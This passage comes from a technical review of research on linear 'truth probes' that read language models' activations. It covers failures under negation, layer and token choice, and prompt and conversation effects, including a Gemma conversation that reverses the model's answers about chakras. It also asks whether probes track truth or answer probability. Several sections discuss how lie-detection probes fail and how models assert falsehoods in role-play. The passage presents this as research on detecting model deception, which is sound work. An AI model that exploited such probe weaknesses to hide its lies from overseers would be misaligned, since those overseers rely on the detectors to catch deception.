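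Negation lowered probe accuracy by 17 to 45 percentage points, and by 35 on average. After retraining, accuracy on negated sentences was still 20 points lower on average than on affirmative ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann infer that the classifiers probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. But a score of 37% is well below chance, so the feature correlates negatively with truth in the negated sentences.

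The retraining is a weaker test than it looks. For the test on scientific facts, only about 3% of the training sentences (550 of roughly 16,600) came from the negated set. The training data also included the affirmative version of every test sentence. A classifier that had memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to label its negation true as well.

### A direction that reverses

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the wrong sign. They found two directions that separate true from false. Along the general direction, $t_G$, true sentences lie on the same side whatever their polarity (whether they are affirmative or negated). Along the other, $t_P$, true and false sentences swap sides when the polarity changes. In simplified form, the activation for a sentence is

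$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\tau$ is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones.

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences points along $t_G + t_P$. A true negated sentence lies at $t_G - t_P$ from the mean, so the probe gives it a score of

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

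The result depends only on which of the two vectors is longer. In this example, $t_G = (1, 0)$, and $t_P$ is either $(0, 1)$ or $(0, 2)$. The activations are measured from the mean.

| Sentence | $\tau$ | $p$ | Activation, $t_P=(0,1)$ | Score, $w=(1,1)$ | Activation, $t_P=(0,2)$ | Score, $w=(1,2)$ | Score, $w=(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
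| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | (−1, −1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

With $t_P = (0, 1)$, the affirmative probe gives both negated sentences a score of 0, so it performs at chance on them. With $t_P = (0, 2)$, it scores the false one above the true one, so its AUROC is 0. The last column is for a probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. The $t_P$ terms cancel in the averages, leaving $t_G$. This probe therefore classifies all four sentences correctly in both cases.

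The cancellation requires a reasonable balance of affirmative and negated sentences. If a fraction $q$ of the training sentences are negated, the difference-of-means direction is $t_G + (1-2q)\,t_P$. With $t_P = (0, 2)$, more than 37.5% of the training sentences must be negated before the probe scores true negated sentences above false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann's 3% would barely change the direction of such a probe, although their nonlinear classifiers could in principle have learned from fewer examples.

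The product $\tau p$ is the truth value the sentence would have without the "not". It is 1 for both sentences about Paris and France, and −1 for both sentences about Paris and Japan. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested in 2023 that a feature such as "close association" could cause this kind of reversal, so $t_P$ may just reflect that Paris and France are closely associated.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$.

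Vicidomini also computed the direction along which true–false pairs of both polarities differed most, without using polarity labels. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$. Unsupervised methods that look for the most prominent difference between true and false sentences may therefore find the one that reverses under negation.

Bürger and colleagues also tested a linear classifier on 52 scenarios in which the model itself lied, and report 93.8% accuracy. So their approach isn't limited to short sentences with and without "not", though 52 scenarios is a small test.

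### How the two directions change with depth

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

They also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explains. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for $t_P$ and 0.10 for $t_G$. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more and $t_P$ was declining. This fits the formula above, which predicts reversed scores wherever $t_P$ is stronger than $t_G$.

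Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions then became perpendicular in later layers, and finally aligned.

Poulis and colleagues say that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. That can't be quite right, because all the training sentences were affirmative, so the probes couldn't have learned to separate sentences by polarity. An AUROC near 0 also requires information about whether the city and country match. The early activations are better described as reflecting this match, but not yet how "not" changes whether the sentence is true.

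They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. The changing shares support this, but they don't undermine the remedy of training on both polarities. That remedy cancels $t_P$ at any layer and works as long as $t_G$ stands out from the noise. Even at the layers where the two-dimensional picture fits best, it leaves some truth-related variance unexplained. If the two directions are perpendicular, they explain about half of that variance at layer 7 and two-thirds at layer 12.

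Depth does not explain every failure on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60, where the reversal should have disappeared if LLaMA-30B worked like the newer Llama model. They used an older model, more varied sentences and nonlinear classifiers, and we can't tell from their experiment which of these differences caused the failure.

Bao and colleagues attribute probes' failures on negated sentences to the model, and conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same facts in eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version.

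However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and they used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. When the directions are equally strong, small differences between topics could push a probe's AUROC above or below 0.5. The result of four topics out of six may therefore depend on the layer as much as on the model.

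The truth of arithmetic statements becomes decodable at later layers than the truth of factual statements. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained and tested on one-operation equations had an AUROC of only about 0.65, while the city probes were already close to 1. By layer 25, the arithmetic probe also did well. Statements that require counting cities in a longer list also become decodable at later layers. A researcher who compared facts and arithmetic only at layer 12 could wrongly conclude that this model barely represents whether equations are correct.

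### How researchers choose a layer

Marks and Tegmark chose their layer by activation patching, copying activations between runs to see which ones changed the model's true-or-false answer. In LLaMA-2-13B, they settled on layer 15 at the full stop. Patching has the advantage of finding activations that affect the output. But the patching prompt contained worked examples and asked for an answer, while the probes were applied to activations from sentences alone, so the best layer may differ. Marks and Tegmark say their visual results don't depend on exactly which middle layer is used, but the choice matters for negation because the angle between the two truth directions changes with depth.

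Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues chose the layer where true and false activations are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. As Poulis and colleagues write it, the ratio is

$$R=\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{true}}-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert \mu_{\text{false}}-\mu\rVert^2}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{false}}},$$

where $V_{\text{true}}$ and $V_{\text{false}}$ are the variances within the two classes. Poulis and colleagues found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks.

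The ratio also depends on which polarities the data include. Suppose $t_G$ is (1, 0) at two layers, while $t_P$ is (0, 2) at the earlier one and (0, 0.5) at the later one, and noise adds a variance of 1 to each class. With affirmative sentences only, $R$ is 5 at the earlier layer and 1.25 at the later one, so a researcher would choose the earlier layer, where a probe trained on those sentences tends to reverse true and false on negated ones. With equal numbers of both polarities, $t_P$ adds to the spread within each class instead of separating the class averages. $R$ is then 0.2 at the earlier layer and 0.8 at the later one, so the researcher would choose the later layer.

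In Llama-2-7B, Bao and colleagues found a clear peak in the ratio only for translations, and suggested that the model represents truth separately for each subject. But they had pooled affirmative and negated sentences, along with "and" and "or" sentences, so a strong $t_P$ could also have kept the ratio low. That would fit their probes' failure on negation in this model.

A third option is to choose the layer with the best score on held-out data, but this score is a poor guide when many layers are nearly perfect. For the city statements, it would give little reason to prefer layer 25 to layer 7, although the two probes treat negated sentences in opposite ways. Vicidomini chose layer 14 for the negation test using only affirmative sentences, so the AUROC of 0.079 does not rule out good transfer at a later layer. Including negated sentences in the validation data would have tested for such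 transfer directly.

Probing at a fixed fraction of the depth makes models with different numbers of layers easier to compare, but the best fraction varies. On datasets other than the synthetic one, Aiersilan found that nonlinear probes peaked at 44–56% of the depth in Llama and Mistral, and at 68–89% in Qwen. The choice of layer matters little within a dataset, since Aiersilan estimates that using one well-chosen layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02. It could matter much more for transfer.

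Levinstein and Herrmann chose late layers because they reasoned that a model must process grammar before it can judge truth. Commenters on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the blog version of their paper, thought middle layers were more promising because late layers deal more with individual tokens. One reported that the 22nd layer was best in an 80-layer Llama model.

The table shows how these choices line up with the results on negation. Percentages are accuracies and decimals are AUROCs.

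| Study | Model | Layer | How they chose it | Affirmative probe on negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | LLaMA-30B | 52, 56, 60 of 60 | late layers | 37–56% |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | variance ratio | above 0.5 on four of six topics |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | all 32 | tested every layer | near 0 in layers 4–10, then recovers |
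| Vicidomini | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14 of 28 | affirmative data | 0.079 |

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi et al., 2026) argues that linear probes on a single layer learn surface features of the wording, and instead follows how activations change from layer to layer. The results on negation partly support this approach, because a feature that looks exactly like truth at layer 7 can be distinguished from it by its decline in later layers. But a probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can also tell the two apart using a single layer.

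### The best of many layers

Trying many layers and reporting the best one inflates the score, because some layers will do well by luck. With 45 true and 45 false statements, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 29 independent useless probes would score about 0.62 on average, which a single one would rarely reach.

Vicidomini measured this effect on real activations by randomly swapping the true and false labels within each of 45 pairs and repeating the analysis, including the search over 29 layers. Over 200 repetitions, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 one time in twenty. The average is below 0.62, probably in part because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so don't provide 29 independent chances at a high score. With the real labels, the best layer reached 0.938, which is far too high to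 be luck, though a score of 0.65 could have been.

Aiersilan appears to have chosen the best layer for each dataset using the same test scores that the paper reports, and each test set has only about 80 answers. This inflates the scores somewhat, but it can't account for AUROCs above 0.9. It is a bigger problem for results between 0.5 and 0.7, where much of the disagreement about transfer lies. The inflation grows if researchers also keep the best of several probes at each layer, as Levinstein and Herrmann did with ten classifiers for each dataset and layer.

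### Choosing a token

The choice of token can change the conclusion in the same way, because the activation at a statement's last word also reflects which word it is. Vicidomini compared the last word with the full stop in six models. A probe on the input vectors, before any layer has processed them, must score exactly 0.5 at the full stop, because the full stop is the same in every sentence. At the last word, the average was 0.534, so the words alone slightly predicted the labels.

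The token position also affected how many dimensions seemed necessary to capture truth. At the full stop, a linear probe trained on the whole activation beat Vicidomini's single direction by an average of 0.094 AUROC, which suggests that one direction misses part of the signal. At the last word, the gap was only 0.016, so a researcher who tested only that position might have concluded that one direction was enough, when it was partly detecting the word itself.

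Some studies found the exact token less important. In initial tests, Levinstein and Herrmann saw little difference between the full stop and the word before it, and they used the word. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon at the end of one prompt template with a full stop, the truth directions in the later layers hardly changed, so the final punctuation mark can't explain the effects they found when they changed the template.

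A commenter on Levinstein and Herrmann's post suggested averaging a probe's scores over all tokens to reduce noise. This avoids picking one token, but it includes tokens that come before the claim is complete. Searching for the best token instead worsens the selection problem because it multiplies the number of activations to try.

*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes on a single activation transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones. The experiments used two open chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B. The last token may have been a poor place to read because it can come well after the false claim in longer texts. It was also a poor place to read in the generated answers that Orgad and colleagues studied.

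## How much do wording, prompt and conversation change what a probe reads?

Wording, prompt and conversation can change a probe's output a great deal. Rewording a question can reduce a probe's accuracy from near-perfect to near chance, and a conversation can reverse its classifications of the claims under discussion. If a probe fails without being retrained on the changed inputs, the activations may still encode truth in a form it doesn't detect. If it still fails after retraining, truth is no longer linearly decodable, at least at that layer and token.

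### Typos, word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements from four datasets and tested ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added up to five typos, inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, translated the statements into French or Spanish, or rearranged them into Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements and flipped the labels to match. For each version, they trained and tested new linear and nonlinear probes on the last token, and separately asked the model whether the statement was correct.

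On simple statements, all three methods began with AUROCs of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Haller and colleagues found that the scores fell as the altered text became less like ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as unsure of each token as if choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

The size of the decline is less certain because the units are unclear. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity. For the linear probe on this model, the slope was −0.46 on the simple statements and −1.89 on MMLU exam questions. They call these slopes standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, and they report one of −5.30. The units are probably percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity. If so, the probe's AUROC would fall by about 9 points on the simple statements and 38 on the exam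 questions when perplexity rises by 20.

The units also affect their finding that the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, was the least robust. Perplexity is measured separately with each model, and a better model may assign lower perplexity to altered text. The same loss of AUROC would then occur over a smaller range of perplexity, making the slope steeper. A flat slope can also mislead, because a probe that starts near chance has little AUROC to lose. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of sizes because its AUROC was only 0.59 before they altered the text.

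They conclude that a model's knowledge is tied to phrasing it saw in training. The decline was about as steep on exam questions the model answers correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain it. But some of their changes may have removed the fact itself, since one wrong letter turns Iran into Iraq. They also picked the layer that worked best on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a garbled word takes a few more layers to process, the information would look lost when it only appears later. Translation is stronger evidence for their conclusion because it lowered AUROC considerably while barely raising perplexity, although the machine translator may have introduced errors.

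After Haller and colleagues retrained the probes, negation did not hurt the performance of either kind. This supports the explanation that probes trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones because they learn the wrong direction, not because the activations lack the information.

Frozen probes can do much worse on a reworded question. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests an "honesty direction" in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA questions in their original wording, but 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, even when the paraphrase only substituted individual words. A direction that depends this much on word choice probably reflects something about the original questions besides honesty. In a paraphrase test by Cho and colleagues, the probe lost only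 7.2% of its performance, but the test left the wording of the answers unchanged.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They trained separate probes on the two versions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For plain, negated and joined statements about cities, the two probes' truth directions were almost perpendicular. But directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another, even though one instruction asked for TRUE or FALSE and another for yes or no.

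They also applied the bare-statement probes unchanged to the prompted statements. AUROC dropped sharply at some layers on plain and negated city statements, and substantially at all layers on lists of cities that the model has to count. It dropped less for the arithmetic probes, with the largest drop at layer 12, where the truth of equations is hard to decode even without an instruction.

Using an instruction in both training and testing improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, it raised the one-operation probe's average AUROC on simple city statements from 0.96 to 1.0. The instruction may help by getting the model to evaluate equations and facts in the same way. In the Gemma models, though, the benefit appeared mainly in probes trained on the counting tasks.

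The change of final punctuation mark doesn't explain these differences, and two other controls suggest that the instruction explains only part of them. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the truth direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with nonsense ("Green table running bright."), the direction moved well away from the bare-statement one, though less far than with a real instruction. Much of the rotation therefore seems to come from reading the activations at a point where the model is about to answer. The improvement in transfer does depend on the instruction, since the nonsense sentence didn't produce it.

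Chat formatting can matter as much as an instruction. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends, and most truth probes are trained on text without them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a probe on bare statements and tested it on new ones in a user's turn. In Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but at chance in layers 24 to 30. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, moved the facts in a probe's training data into the assistant's turn and read the token that ends the turn. These changes raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.885 on true and false answers that followed the same persona prompt. Some reports that truth directions fail in conversation may therefore reflect a mismatch between the training and test formats.

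### Premises placed before a statement

Earlier text can also be evidence for or against a claim. If the text says that some children are playing in water, the claim that they are wet becomes more likely, and a truth probe's reading should rise. *Truth-value judgment in language models* sets out which shifts are reasonable. Its experiments put premises before a claim and label each premise in the prompt as correct or incorrect. The claims come from descriptions of pictures the model can't see and from school science questions.

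| What comes before the claim | What the reading should do |
|---|---|
| A supporting premise, affirmed | rise or stay the same |
| A contradicting premise, affirmed | fall or stay the same |
| An unrelated premise | stay the same |
| A premise replaced by random characters | stay the same |
| A supporting premise, denied | depends on whether the model accepts the denial |

Two results are defensible for the last row. If the model treats the prompt as true, denying a supporting premise should not raise the probe's reading. If the model relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, affirming and denying the premise should have the same effect. A probe that responds to premises can't fully meet both standards, so the researchers score it against each separately.

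One of their probes for Llama-2-7B, a difference-of-means probe, was trained on science claims without any premises, but its direction still responded to context. On average, it gave supported claims a 0.49 probability of being true with no premise, 0.71 when the prompt affirmed the premises and 0.54 when it denied them. For contradicted claims, affirming the premises lowered the average from 0.49 to 0.31.

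It also responds to context that should make no difference. To measure this, the researchers divide the shift from an irrelevant premise by the shift from the real one:

$$\frac{\lvert p(\text{claim after irrelevant premise})-p(\text{claim alone})\rvert}{\lvert p(\text{claim after real premise})-p(\text{claim alone})\rvert}.$$

For the same probe, this ratio averaged 0.79 for unrelated premises and 0.68 for random characters. If a relevant premise moves a reading from 0.5 to 0.7, a ratio of 0.79 means an unrelated one moves it by about 0.16, in either direction. On the picture descriptions, the ratio for the corresponding probe was 1.10, so unrelated premises moved its readings about as much as relevant ones. Training on claims with their premises in place lowered the ratio on the science data to 0.61, still far from zero.

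These errors may come from the model as much as from the probe. The researchers also computed the ratio for unrelated premises from the probabilities the model gives to "correct" and "incorrect", and got 0.90 on the science claims and 1.41 on the picture descriptions. If irrelevant text distracted the model, even a perfectly accurate probe would produce large errors. Other evidence suggests this happens. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which, in over 60% of cases, six models disregarded an answer they had learned in training when a passage came before the question, whether or not the passage was relevant.

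An intervention on Llama-2-13B shows that some of the sensitivity to context is real inference. Moving the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along the truth direction lowered readings for the claims the premises supported by up to about ten percentage points, and raised readings for the claims they contradicted. The model therefore uses something along this direction to connect a premise to a later claim.

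Chat training may make models more likely to accept claims in the prompt. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, affirming or denying a premise in the prompt changed probe readings more in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version.

### Falsehoods early in a conversation

Text after a statement can't change the activations already computed for it, but it does change the activations at the last token. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* turns 5,202 true and false statements into three kinds of short conversation, each ending with the assistant making the statement. It then lengthens them with unrelated small talk. Probes transferred well between the short formats but poorly to the longer ones.

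A badly placed threshold doesn't fully explain this failure, because the researchers subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which removes any constant shift that a format causes. Their results therefore don't carry over directly to a detector that is given only one conversation of an unfamiliar kind, since it has no average to subtract.

Adding a fixed instruction to the end of every conversation, in training and in testing, greatly improved transfer from short conversations to long ones. The instruction was to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. A control instruction to count letters also helped, but less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from always reading the probe after the same words, and the rest presumably comes from directing the model back to the false statement. Adding the instruction also slightly reduced transfer between some of the short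 formats.

The exact wording of a closing question seems to matter little if researchers train a separate probe for each version. Cooney trained probes on models' replies to a follow-up question. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies) was 0.82 when the question was "Did you lie" and 0.79 when it asked whether the reply was honest or truthful. Poulis and colleagues similarly found close agreement between differently worded instructions.

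### Claims that change sides during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked readings from turn to turn in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes–no questions, attached each possible answer in turn, and read the activation at the "Yes" or "No". They trained a linear probe on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, and summarised its scores $s$ on other questions by a margin:

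$$\text{margin}=\sum_i \big[s(q_i,\text{right answer})-s(q_i,\text{wrong answer})\big].$$

A question adds 3 to the margin if its right answer scores 2 and its wrong answer scores −1, and subtracts 3 if those scores are swapped. Lowering both scores by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged, so a negative margin means that the probe scores wrong answers higher than right ones on average.

Lampinen and colleagues first tested the probe with a short exchange in which a user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two false answers. The margin on general questions became negative. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples, labelled according to the facts, to its training data. The new probe had to identify the factual answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

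They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on general questions but became negative on questions about each conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
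|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The reversal also appeared when Lampinen and colleagues held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. They could not run the same test on Qwen3 14B because it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation. Its readings did reverse on opposite day, however. The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result because the gold label for a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is open to dispute.

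One explanation is that the model might still separate true from false claims about chakras, but along a direction that the frozen probe doesn't read. Steering gives this some support. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction that pushes Gemma towards "yes" when there is no conversation had the opposite effect on the chakra questions after the chakra conversation. However, they read this direction before the answer, so it isn't the one their probe uses.

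The stable readings on general facts count against a rotation of the whole truth direction, but they are stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose a layer where the probe still worked on general questions during these conversations. The pattern did hold across most later layers. The direction could still have rotated for one topic only, and a probe trained on chakra questions at the end of the conversation could detect that.

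Another explanation is that the model's beliefs changed. Its answers changed along with the readings, which fits this explanation, but the readings also reversed very easily, which would be odd for beliefs. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth each time Gemma switched sides. In the chakra conversation, the readings moved part of the way back after one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier replies.

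Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model is playing a role. This fits the swings in the argument. It also fits the much weaker effect of science-fiction stories that the model has supposedly written at a user's request, since it makes no claims in its own voice there. But it does not settle what the probe measures. If Gemma kept its own view of chakras while playing along, the output of a probe for that view should not have changed. Either this probe reads what is true within the role, or the activations at the answer contain no separate view.

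Role-play doesn't always have this effect. When Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, the model asserted the figures' false beliefs, but its truth readings for those beliefs barely changed.

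## Is the probe reading truth, or how probable the model finds an answer?

Truth probes can detect more than the probability of a sentence, but many may detect which answer the model assigns a higher probability rather than which answer is true. Truth and probability are hard to separate because language models usually assign higher probabilities to true sentences than to false ones. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where the false answer is more probable. They have also shifted activations along truth directions to see which answers become more probable.

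### When probable text is false

Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-70B, a statement's truth correlates strongly with its log-probability, at 0.85 for statements about city locations and 0.95 for translations. For negated statements, the correlations are negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability among countries, which makes the sentence false.

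Marks and Tegmark tested how a probe for probability alone would behave. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, each ending with either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart also separated true translations from false ones. The probes scored worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond plausibility.

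This check shows that a probability probe is not a truth probe, but a truth probe could still rely partly on probability. A probe trained only on affirmative city statements might well do this, and its classifications would then reverse on negated statements, as they do for probes at early layers. The direction that flips under negation may therefore partly reflect probability. A probe that classifies both affirmative and negated statements correctly can't be relying on the probability of the sentence alone.

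Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. They trained another probe to separate falsehoods that people of a historical period believed from falsehoods that nobody believed, and found that its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This suggests that plausibility and truth are distinct, but Ying and colleagues' comparison of cosines showed that a low ordinary cosine is only weak evidence of that.

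### The answer-mass hypothesis

Even if a probe doesn't read the probability of a sentence, it might read how probable the model finds an answer, however the model words it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that this is what probes for correctness, safety and social bias have in common. They group together all the continuations of a question $q$ that give the same answer $a$, and define the answer's mass as their total probability:

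$$m_q(a)=\sum_{y\text{ gives }a}P(y\mid q).$$

Suppose a model asked for 7 × 8 writes "56" with probability 0.25, "It is 56" with 0.20, "7 × 8 = 56" with 0.15 and "54" with 0.40. The most probable single continuation is wrong, but the model is still more likely to answer 56 than 54, because the three continuations that give 56 have a total probability of 0.60.

The hypothesis is that one direction $w$, shared across questions, orders answers by mass. If $\bar h_q(a)$ is the average activation at the end of answer $a$, then

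$$w\cdot\big(\bar h_q(a)-\bar h_q(b)\big)>0\quad\text{whenever}\quad m_q(a)>m_q(b).$$

A probe along $w$ would look like a truth probe on questions where the right answer has the most probability mass. It would separate right answers from wrong ones less clearly as their masses came closer together, and it would score the wrong answer higher wherever that answer had more mass.

Yu and colleagues estimate each answer's probability mass in two ways. For open questions, they sample many responses and count how often each answer appears. For multiple-choice questions, they average the model's scores for the option letters over different orders of the options, so that a bias toward a letter such as A cancels out.

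They also trained probes on the last token of the question, before any answer, to predict how concentrated the masses are, measured by $\sum_a m_q(a)^2$. Given two new questions, these probes picked the one with the more concentrated answers 63% to 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe could therefore predict answer correctness fairly well by detecting when the model's answers are spread out, without assessing the answer itself.

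### Same labels, opposite masses

In their most direct test, Yu and colleagues trained two correctness probes, always labelling the right answer positive. They trained one only on pairs in which the right answer had far more probability mass than the wrong one, and the other only on pairs in which it had far less. They then used both probes to pick answers to the same new questions, across four base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and three multiple-choice datasets.

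If the probes read truth, the probability masses in the training pairs should hardly matter. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, however, the probe trained on aligned pairs chose the right answer more often than a baseline that picks the option text with the highest average log-probability per token. The probe trained on conflicting pairs chose the right answer less often than the baseline. Scoring below this baseline doesn't necessarily mean scoring below chance, so this result alone doesn't establish a complete reversal.

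The effect was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote 128 worked solutions to each problem, and each probe picked one. The aligned probe picked a right solution for 78.72% of 188 problems and the conflict probe for 70.74%, a difference of 15 problems. In the conflict probe's training data, the right answer appeared about 26 times out of 128 on average and the wrong one about 102 times. A probe that had learned only to prefer rare answers should have done very badly, except on problems where nearly all the solutions agreed. But a solution picked at random would be right as often as the model is on average, so 70.74% doesn't establish that the conflict probe detected correctness.

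The results on all these datasets could come from a probe that responds to both truth and mass. Suppose the activations for a right and a wrong answer differ by $t+m$ when the right answer has more mass and by $t-m$ when it has less, where $t$ reflects truth, $m$ reflects mass and the two are perpendicular. A difference-of-means probe trained on conflicting pairs points along $t-m$. If the mass signal is stronger, the probe scores the wrong answers to aligned questions higher, as with negated sentences, even though a truth signal is present. Training on equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs would cancel $m$ and show whether any signal remains.

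Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers. For each of 100 questions, they paired the wrong answers with the highest and lowest mass and trained a probe to tell which had more. They tested these probes, along with others trained on pairs with small or large differences in mass, on 1,165 four-option school science questions. The table gives the share of questions for which each method chose the right option; chance is 25%.

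| Model | Log-probability of the option text | Probe, small mass differences | Probe, large mass differences | Probe, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 55.5% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 59.8% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 42.8% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 48.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

A probe can therefore look like a good truth probe even if its training included no right answers. The comparison with log-probability somewhat favors the probes, because their training targets came from the model's choice of letter, which may indicate the right option better than the probability of the option's text does. On SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, the probes trained on wrong answers also beat log-probability in all four models, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

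### Mass or belief?

These experiments separate answer mass from the gold label, but not from what the model believes. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia puts most of its mass on "Sydney", so "Canberra" and "Sydney" would make a conflicting pair. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would learn the wrong sign from such pairs, just as a probe for mass would. The probes trained on wrong answers have the same ambiguity, because wrong answers with more mass are probably also the ones the model considers closer to true.

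To test whether a probe tracks a model's belief or just an answer's probability, researchers need cases where the model favours an answer it would otherwise reject. Von Klinski and colleagues made false answers more probable by using examples that reward wrong answers. Probes trained on plain statements kept AUROCs of 0.98 or more, though one deception probe fell to 0.399. The accurate probes can't have been ranking answers by their probability in that prompt. They could still have been detecting which answer the model would give without the examples, which is close to what most people would mean by its belief.

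In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) provide a different kind of evidence against the view that a probe reads only how probable the model finds an answer. They took about 1,700 factual questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three open chat models. For each question, they compared methods by the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which each method scored the right answer higher. A linear probe did better than the answer's probability, its length-normalised probability or the model's probability of calling the answer true. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

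In 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An answer missing from 1,000 samples almost certainly has a probability below 1%, and the model's most frequent wrong answers must often have had a much higher one. A probe that tracked only probability would have ranked the right answer near the bottom. But some record labels and manufacturers are the right answer to many questions, so a probe trained on the same four kinds of question could also have learned to score common answers higher.

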